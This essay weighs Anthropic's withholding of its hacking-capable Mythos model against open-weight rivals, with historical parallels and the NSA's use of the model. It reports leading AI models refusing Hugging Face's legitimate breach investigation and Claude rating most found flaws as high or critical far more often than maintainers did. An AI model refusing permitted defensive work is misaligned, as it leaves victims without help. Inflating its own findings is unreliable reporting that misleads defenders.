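| 4 November | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, as open weights | Comparable to Mythos 5 on new simulated networks |

OpenAI was only weeks behind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute took GPT-5.5's result as a sign that the recent jump in hacking ability wasn't limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so it gave criminals less freedom than an open-weight model would, but Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model this capable.

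After the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, some people said the head start was over. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, wrote that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, at detecting vulnerabilities, citing tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* pointed out that such results don't show it could match Mythos at building exploits or carrying out a whole attack.

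Government tests support eWeek. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only as good as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. The American institute CAISI also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 had therefore caught up with the models that came before Mythos Preview.

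Kimi K3 came closer in July. It completed the simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos Preview in April. But it failed to take full control of the target with any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best American models did so with 20 on average, according to NIST. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights under a restrictive licence. The licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack on a hospital.

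In August, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% at finding known flaws in the company's own tests, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai has a product to promote, and its tests measured the skill on which open models had already come closest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model for which there was strong evidence that it matched a Mythos model at whole attacks.

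On this evidence, defenders had almost four months before anyone could download a model that sometimes completed the same attack as Mythos Preview, and about seven months before anyone could download a clearly comparable one. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot had one five months later.

Some defenders used that time well. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, and other large software companies shipped far more patches than usual. But when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, two days after Anthropic's November count, maintainers had thousands of reported flaws with no known fix. Attackers who couldn't read the secret reports could now use a similar model to look for the same flaws.

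Withholding may also have slowed competitors. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 partly on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. If so, that would help explain why GLM-5.2 resembled models on public sale more than Mythos Preview, whose outputs few people could collect. This explanation is a guess, and Moonshot's progress shows that any such obstacle didn't last long.

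### Alternatives to withholding the whole model

Most people lose little when a developer releases a model with safeguards that block its dangerous capabilities. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

People who defend computers notice the safeguards on AI models much more than attackers do. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was investigating a break-in it had suffered that involved OpenAI's models. Leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to an August 2026 Axios article. A determined attacker could have downloaded the same model.

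Verification programmes, which vet users by profession, are meant to prevent cases like this. An approved security team can get help that Fable otherwise refuses, and Anthropic by default keeps records of the team's use for 30 days to look for misuse. Vetting by profession is fairer than choosing 50 partners, because anyone who does the relevant work can apply. Checking where someone works is also easier than finding out what they intend.

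Vetting still favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. A student or the sole maintainer of a small program may find it harder to prove who they are, even if thousands of companies depend on that program. Vetting also has to happen before an emergency, because a company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait for somebody to review its application. A developer that relies on vetting should therefore offer advance approval and a fast route for victims.

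Z.ai tried a short version of this approach with GLM-5.3. It gave the model to selected security partners first and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model afterwards. Maintainers needed about two weeks to patch one serious flaw, so the delay can't have given them long to deal with many.

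A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning a dangerous subject by leaving that material out of training. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it cut the model's hacking score only from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, according to The Next Web, so the filtering removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain.

The evidence for this method is better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. Attempts to teach them the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text), largely failed. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were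 also small, and much larger models may be better at working out the missing material.

Making a particular pathogen requires specialised facts, and a developer can filter many of the documents containing them out of a model's training data. Hacking depends much more on understanding code, an ability that companies want their coding models to have. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological misuse of open-weight models than against their use for hacking. But it takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers, whereas a developer can lift a hosted model's safeguards for approved users.

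### Who went without?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion. In the same week Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers would probably need the most advanced security tools, which means that at most about one in a thousand of them had access to Mythos Preview.

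In its defence, Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software many others use. Fixing a flaw in Linux protects a clinic in Nairobi as well as a bank in New York, if both install the update. This is a good reason to start with large suppliers, but their fixes don't protect programs that only one organisation uses, such as a hospital's booking system or a government's tax database. Nor do they correct badly configured networks, which were a large part of why the first British simulations were easy to attack.

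Access also varied by location. The June group included organisations in fourteen countries friendly to the United States, including Canada, Germany, India and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. None of the countries named was in Africa or Latin America, though the list may have been incomplete. Anthropic said it intended to extend access much further. Until it did, a government in Nigeria or Peru could benefit from other people's patches but couldn't use the model to look for flaws in its own systems.

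AI researchers had a different complaint. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, describes resentment at "silent safeguards" that affected researchers using Anthropic's models, and thinks Z.ai timed its release to benefit from it. Researchers can plan around an open refusal, but a hidden restriction might make them report a safeguard's effect as the model's real limit. A developer can fix this without giving up any safety by telling users when a safeguard has changed an answer.

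These costs are easier to justify over nine weeks than over several years. They also fell unevenly, because a large company in the programme could use the model for free, while a small one that was just as exposed got nothing until June. Anthropic could have reserved some places for small hospitals, schools and councils, perhaps by paying security firms to scan their systems. The firms would have needed vetting, but their clients would not, since they would have received the results without using the model.

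### Was the danger a sales pitch?

Claiming that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it, as Willison pointed out in April, although he believed Anthropic's caution was probably justified. Garrity of VulnCheck was more suspicious. He wondered whether the project was mostly marketing, because Anthropic had claimed at launch to have found thousands of serious flaws but offered little evidence.

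Some of the record supports him. Garrity found that among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and maintainers in the September ledger, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's launch figures relied heavily on the model's own ratings, so they probably overstated how many serious flaws it had found.

But an exaggerated claim can still be largely true. Mozilla had no obvious reason to invent 271 vulnerabilities in its own browser, and AISI doesn't sell AI models. Z.ai, which makes its reputation by giving models away, still thought GLM-5.3 risky enough to hold back for two weeks. It may have wanted publicity as well, but it had no interest in persuading people that only closed American companies can be trusted with such models.

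A related charge is that talk of danger protects established companies. In *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, the AI newsletter The Batch says a few leading developers have promoted a story that open models are dangerous because hackers can use them, while closed models with strong guardrails keep everyone safe. Both claims favour the companies making them.

The charge doesn't fit the decision to withhold Mythos Preview very well. A company that keeps its own product off the market for nine weeks leaves customers free to buy from someone else. The charge fits better when a company asks the government to restrict open-weight models, because those rules would bind its competitors. By August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate those models, according to Axios. Lawmakers should ask for stronger evidence from a company that would profit from the rule, and shouldn't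 treat its decision to withhold its own model as proof that others need legal restrictions.

### Ben Thompson's case for open models

In March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that open models make the world safer. He gave three reasons, and events since then have tested each one.

His first reason is that if all AI systems were closed, their owners would have unimaginable power. For a few weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic's executives did decide which companies could use the best available tool to search their own code. That was a lot of influence for a private company, but OpenAI soon had a similar model, and neither firm could use its model to rule anyone. So far, competition between closed developers has limited this power as much as open models have.

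The danger would be greater if one developer got years ahead, and open models help protect against that. But they spread power less evenly than the word "open" suggests. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but it has 2.8 trillion weights, and few people own enough hardware to run it. Most would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which could refuse to serve them.

This reason is also hard to reconcile with Thompson's wider argument. He says he would rather the US government held such power than Amodei. But publishing a model's weights would take control away from the government too, and give its adversaries the same model. Someone who wants AI under state control because it may become as important as nuclear weapons cannot easily also argue that everyone should be able to download it.

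Thompson's second reason has held up best. He argued that a few responsible companies can't guarantee safety because others have enormous incentives to build their own models. OpenAI took weeks to produce a model similar to Mythos Preview, and Moonshot took seven months to publish a comparable one. Anthropic's restraint therefore could not keep this hacking ability from criminals permanently. Anthropic itself expected others to catch up within a year and presented its programme as a head start. There is still a good case for withholding such a model for several months.

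His third reason is that AI will be the best defence against AI, so more of it is safer than less and open models are safer in the end. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for the first claim. Z.ai also says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects. Open models are useful to defenders in other ways. A hospital can run them on its own computers without sending records elsewhere, and AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

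Attackers benefit from the same lower costs. British officials found in the autumn that criminals were using cheap open models, and Axios reported in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. So far, more AI has helped much more with finding flaws than with getting them fixed. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to fix a whole list, and Anthropic's dashboard shows how slowly that list shrinks. More AI could eventually favour defenders if it also writes and tests reliable patches, as some of Anthropic's partners already use it to do, but in 2026 this wasn't yet happening quickly enough in open-source software.

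Thompson also moves too quickly from AI in general to open weights. Defenders can use a hosted model such as Fable 5.2, or apply for Mythos 5.2, without its developer giving criminals a permanent copy. Open models are most valuable to defenders when hosted ones refuse legitimate work, so better vetting would weaken his case considerably. Even if he is right about software, nothing that happened in 2026 supports the same conclusion for biology, where defences take much longer to build.

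## What happened to earlier technologies kept from the public?

People who say a weapon belongs with the state usually have the atomic bomb in mind, and the bomb did end up with the state. But governments and scientists have tried to keep many other dangerous things from the public, and some of those efforts ended very differently. Germ weapons, poison gas, a laboratory-made bird flu, encryption software and a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA) help test whether keeping something from the public has in practice meant reserving it for the state.

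### Nuclear fission

Physicists tried to keep fission secret before any government did. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, heard that German chemists had split uranium. A bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei in a chain reaction. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls writing to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February. He suggested that if fission did release neutrons, physicists in England, France and America should discuss it privately and publish nothing.

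In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes how the plan developed. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists and several Americans agreed, but Joliot's group refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees, and they feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. They had also probably seen a news release that wrongly implied Americans had already announced their main result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, in that one group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan.

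Szilard had more success in 1940. The US government's uranium committee wouldn't impose secrecy, so the physicists did it themselves. They held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, abandoned graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The Americans also held back a paper that in effect described how to make plutonium. From June 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed papers on fission before American journals printed them.

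Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can know whether it would have, but the secret was worth keeping because the Germans had the wrong answer about carbon. The secrecy also misled the British, who were allies and likewise thought carbon an unlikely choice. The journals published the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

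The physicists who wanted to keep fission research secret also wanted the government to pay for it. Smyth's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, traces both efforts largely to the small group around Szilard. They feared a German bomb, not what ordinary Americans would do with uranium, so keeping fission out of the journals and bringing it to Washington served the same purpose. The government first provided $6,000 for materials in February 1940, and by November 1941 it had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000.

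After the war, Congress turned wartime control into law. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Making an atomic weapon without the Commission's permission became a crime. But the military couldn't set its own terms under this state monopoly. The Commission was a civilian body, and the armed forces received bombs only when the President directed it.

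The Act still let the Commission give small amounts of fissionable material to researchers and doctors, as long as nobody received enough for a bomb. The Commission had to take the material back from anyone who used it for something other than their declared purpose. This is close to the vetted access that AI companies now offer. In 1954 Congress went further and let private companies run reactors under licence.

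The rules on information were harsher. Nearly all knowledge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power was "born classified", Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information*, meaning it was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even somebody who had never worked for the government. The first draft of the law would have left basic science unrestricted, but its drafters struggled to separate the science from the technology, and Congress decided that weapons, power and research were largely inseparable. AI developers have a similar problem when a model's useful and dangerous abilities depend on the same weights.

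Secrecy alone didn't preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, described the hydrogen bomb so accurately that the US government went to court to stop his article. It eventually dropped the case, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, and his magazine printed the article. Yet as far as anyone knows, no private group has built a nuclear bomb. That is much more because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get than because bomb designs are secret.

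### Biological and chemical weapons

In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but would not destroy its own bombs first (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, *Liminal 1946*, 2013). The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Governments later made more progress in controlling biological and chemical weapons.

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). Nixon gave up the American weapons in 1969, and governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*).

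The ban therefore depends on purpose. A government laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Each member country must also ban these weapons within its own territory, so the ban applies to private citizens through national law.

Nobody is certain why Nixon gave up biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would adopt them as a cheap answer to US nuclear weapons. If so, the United States gave up weapons it could do without, partly in the hope that weaker countries wouldn't try to acquire them.

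The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also allows peaceful and protective work, but a government may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection. The treaty also has inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The biological treaty has no formal verification system, and the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* gives this as the reason that treaty has progressed more slowly.

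Governments have broken both treaties. The Soviet Union ran an extensive biological weapons programme through the 1970s and 1980s, working on diseases including smallpox and plague. Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in January 1992. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports that the US State Department concluded in 2025 that North Korea had an offensive programme. Outsiders have little way to check such a claim without inspectors.

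Chemical weapons inspectors have achieved more. In July 2023 they confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of its 27,770 declared tonnes of chemical weapons. But declared weapons are easier to count than hidden ones. Syria declared weapons at 26 sites when it joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW later suspected about 100 more, according to the Associated Press (2026). International investigators found that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons for years after the country joined.

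The inspectors made their breakthrough only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type Assad's forces used in the 2013 Ghouta massacre, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, as Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports.

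Inspectors can suspect for a decade that a government is cheating without being able to stop it. Still, the treaties have eliminated the largest declared chemical arsenals, and a government that wants these weapons now has to hide them. The treaties kept the weapons from states as well as the public, at least where states kept their word.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Wild H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. That December a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would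 let someone repeat the experiments.

The advice wasn't binding, but the journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to send the full details only to scientists and health agencies that needed them. Nobody found a workable way to do this in time. Flu researchers agreed to pause their experiments. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

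In March the panel reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets that caught his virus through the air didn't die of it. The panel had also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the panel's original advice.

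No army took over the research in the meantime. The full papers stayed with the researchers, editors, reviewers and officials who already had them. But the Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as a sensitive export and made him apply for a licence, which he did under protest.

As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the papers in an attack. That is weak evidence that the panel was right to relent, because an attack would have been unlikely in any given year whatever it decided. The US government later turned its attention to experiments that hadn't happened yet. In 2014 it paused funding for work that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, then resumed it in 2017 with a special review of each project. It is easier to decide against an experiment than to keep its results secret afterwards, and the same is true of training a model.

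### Encryption

Governments did most serious encryption research until the 1970s. Then academics began to publish strong methods of their own, and the NSA worried that foreign governments would use them. Officials saw a parallel with nuclear secrets. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 congressional committee report, covered both encryption and restricted nuclear data.

US export law classed encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Americans could use strong encryption at home, but a company needed a licence to sell it abroad and could usually get one only for products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying the possibilities on a network of ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Americans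 could use at home, would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed permission, and it told him to get an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restricted it before publication. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. That decision never became settled law, because the court agreed to hear the case again and the government then changed the rules.

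The government had already moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. From January 2000, companies could sell ordinary products with keys of any length after a technical review, and anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government. Bernstein's case and commerce both added to the pressure to loosen the rules. American firms were losing customers to foreign firms that sold strong encryption, and people wouldn't type credit card numbers into websites that a student could spy on. PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, had been circulating abroad since 1991.

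Encryption is an awkward test of the claim that a technology withheld from the public goes to the state, because the American public had it all along. The export controls applied to foreigners, as did the US order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But they also weakened security at home, because many companies preferred to make one product, with the weaker encryption, for every market. In 2015, after these limits had been lifted, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

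Agencies that couldn't keep strong encryption from the public looked for flaws in it so they could still read other people's messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to get around encryption, including by influencing technical standards.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA also collected flaws in ordinary software. One was in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and the agency built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Microsoft couldn't fix the flaw during that time because it didn't know about it.

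The National Security Agency did not tell Microsoft about the Windows flaw behind its EternalBlue hacking tool until it learned that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online for anyone to download. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix came out, WannaCry, software that locked files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next without anybody clicking on anything.

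WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit, and the White House later blamed the Russian military. Both attacks relied on a flaw that the NSA had kept secret to help the United States spy on its adversaries.

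Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to thieves taking some of the US military's Tomahawk missiles. The comparison makes the NSA look better than it should. Storing a missile doesn't make other people easier to attack, but keeping the flaw secret left every affected Windows user exposed, including American hospitals and the US government. The leaked tool could also be copied and posted online, unlike a missile.

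If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable by 2017. The agency could reply that it gained valuable intelligence and that organisations had almost two months to install the fix. Outsiders can't judge the intelligence, which remains secret, but the victims do share some of the blame. Still, a government that keeps a flaw secret risks someone stealing it or finding it independently, and EternalBlue shows how much damage can follow.

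### Three outcomes and what produced them

These cases had three outcomes: state monopoly, prohibition for everyone and general release. Only the atomic bomb became a lasting state monopoly. EternalBlue was a state monopoly at first, but later anyone could download it for free. The cases are well known rather than randomly chosen, and including stealth aircraft or nuclear submarines would add more state monopolies. Still, these cases show that keeping a technology from the public doesn't automatically give the state a monopoly on it.

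The table compares the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| | Scarce materials | Can outsiders check a ban? | Value for defence | Military usefulness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Partly, by watching nuclear material | Mainly deterrence | Very high | State monopoly |
| Biological weapons | Few | Poorly | Research can lead to vaccines | Limited for a nuclear power | Prohibition, with violations |
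| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients | Fairly well for declared stocks | Research can lead to antidotes | Limited for a nuclear power | Prohibition, with violations |
| Bird flu papers | A sample and a laboratory | Poorly | Helps officials watch for dangerous strains | Low | General release after six months |
| Encryption | None | Poorly | Its main use | High | General release |
| EternalBlue | None | Poorly | High once the software's maker knows of the flaw | High | State secret, then general release |
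| Leading AI models | Chips, mainly for training | Poorly for uses, better for large data centres | High for software, less clear for biology | High | Not yet settled |

**Scarce materials** made the nuclear monopoly last, because the American government could own the country's plutonium. Nobody could own the mathematics behind encryption. AI falls in between, since training a leading model takes scarce chips but copying one doesn't. If a government had taken sole control of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the secret would have stayed valuable for only about seven months, until an open-weight model caught up. To keep its advantage longer, the government would have had to control chips, or other countries' developers, far more tightly than anyone does now.

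Whether a ban can be verified affects whether governments keep it more than whether they sign it. They signed the biological weapons treaty even though it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union then cheated on a huge scale. A ban on using AI for hacking would be at least as hard to check, because defenders use the same models. Limits on training the largest models might be easier to verify, since big data centres need a lot of power and are hard to hide. But a finished model fits on a few hard drives, so copies could be hidden from inspectors, who in Syria could only count the weapons they found.

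A technology's **defensive value** is a reason to release it generally, especially when ordinary people need the defence. Encryption spread because banks, shops and their customers all needed it. Models that find software flaws also meet this condition, but it is less clear that models with strong biological abilities do. Publishing the bird flu papers in full gave health officials some help, but it didn't give the public a vaccine.

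**Military usefulness** makes a technology harder to prohibit. Nuclear powers could give up biological and chemical weapons because they had more reliable ways to threaten an enemy. AI models can help a military with code, intelligence and planning, so governments are unlikely to renounce them altogether.

Leading AI models as a whole therefore resemble encryption more than the atomic bomb. The most likely outcome is that most of their abilities reach everyone after a delay, while governments keep some specialised tools secret. Much better verification or a developer pulling years ahead of the rest could change that.

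Help with biological and chemical weapons is different because existing treaties cover it. A government that used an unrestricted model to design a germ weapon would break the Biological Weapons Convention, just as it would if it used a team of microbiologists. It could still legally use the model for vaccines and protective research. The Soviet programme shows why other countries might not believe a government that claimed to be doing only that.

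## Does keeping a model from the public justify giving it to the military?

Deciding that something is too dangerous to sell to the public does not settle whether an army should have it. Many countries ban private citizens from owning assault rifles but issue them to soldiers, while nearly every government has promised by treaty to give up nerve gas.

People who compare AI models to weapons often don't explain why keeping a model from the public would justify giving it to the military. In April 2026, the White House was negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. Those are separate claims, and the case for military use depends mostly on the claim that the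 tools would help.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the case for giving the military a withheld model goes like this:

1. The model's abilities are dangerous in untrained or hostile hands.
2. Rival states have these abilities or soon will.
3. A lawful government is more accountable than the public at large, and better able to keep the model secure.
4. So the government, including its armed forces, should have the model.

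The first premise alone implies nothing about the military. It is a reason to keep the model from people who are untrained or hostile, and a developer could do that by giving it only to hospitals and software companies, or by deleting it. The case for military use also does not depend on this premise. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The military wanted Gemini because it was useful, even though anyone could use it.

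The second premise matters only if having an ability helps a military against a rival that also has it. That is true of finding flaws in software, because a military can search its own networks for flaws before an enemy does. It is much less true of designing germs or poisons, because an army threatened with nerve gas needs masks and antidotes more than its own nerve gas.

The third premise makes the wrong comparison. A museum would look after a smallpox sample better than most families would, but nobody should send one to a museum. If the public won't have the model either way, the decision should depend on whether the world is safer with the military having it than without.

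If the premises still hold after these corrections, they show that a developer is permitted to supply its own military. Showing that it has a duty to do so requires two further premises, that refusing would leave people in serious danger and that nobody else could help. A swimmer alone on a beach has a duty to try to save a drowning child, but the duty would be much weaker if six lifeguards were already in the water.

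Anthropic is rarely the only company that can supply the military, which weakens the case that it has a duty to do so. By August 2026, Pentagon officials said that other companies' models had replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that had used it. Mythos Preview was harder to replace, and one recently departed official said that shutting off its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". But OpenAI had a model with similar hacking ability within weeks, so any duty specific to Anthropic would have lasted only briefly. If every developer refused, the industry might be failing in a duty, but in 2026 several companies were eager to sell.

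### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, got Mythos Preview while it was unavailable to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the agency had the model even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first used the model on its own systems, then began testing Microsoft's for vulnerabilities.

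In early June the Financial Times reported that the agency was also using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, breaking into other people's computers to spy or cause disruption. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, adapting the model and guiding staff in using it. According to a summary by TechSpot, one person close to the arrangement thought Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the Pentagon's ban did not cover this work.

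The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources. Nobody outside the arrangement knew whether the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation, or whether Anthropic's engineers had taken part in one. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

Later that month, after the government restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, although the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

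Around the same time, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. A US official told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that this was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system so that its owner can fix it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that, according to the official, the model did find flaws in classified systems.

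The fullest later account is a New York Times article from August, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). In it, officials say the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's own defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks.

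The evidence for the offensive purpose is therefore much stronger than it was in June. But the August account doesn't show that anyone has used Mythos to break into a foreign network, since a team can rehearse an attack on a copy of the network in a laboratory.

Small Wars Journal (2026) said that helping the NSA conflicted with Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos, that people might turn it into a weapon. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic probably saw no conflict, because its demands to the Pentagon had always been about protecting Americans.

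Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers found them, but an agency that wants to break into a computer needs the flaw to stay unfixed. If Mythos finds a flaw in software that only a foreign army uses, the NSA can exploit it without exposing anyone else. If it finds one in Windows, the agency must choose, as it did with EternalBlue, between telling Microsoft and keeping the flaw secret so it can exploit it.

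Giving the NSA the model fits Anthropic's reason for withholding it from the public only if the agency reports the flaws it finds in widely used software. The US government has a process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but it keeps most of the decisions secret. Anthropic could have made disclosure a condition of sending its engineers, but neither side has said that it did.

### The case for supplying the military

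Governments have a duty to protect people from foreign attack, and hostile states were using hackers before Mythos. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Jen Easterly, who ran the US civilian cyber-defence agency at the time, told the New York Times that AI could amplify such hacking abilities. To protect a water system, a government needs to know what weaknesses an attacker could find in it with an AI model.

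Refusing to supply one's own military also doesn't keep AI from that military's enemies. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic found hostile actors using its commercial models despite the safeguards. A developer that can't fully stop these actors has a good reason to help those who defend against them.

Anthropic had accepted this reasoning long before its dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He said Anthropic had been the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational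 planning and cyber operations.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies can't simply abstain from using AI militarily, because he expects that only comparably powerful AI will be able to stop drones and hackers directed by powerful AI. Each generation of AI may also help build the next, so a country that gets ahead might stay ahead.

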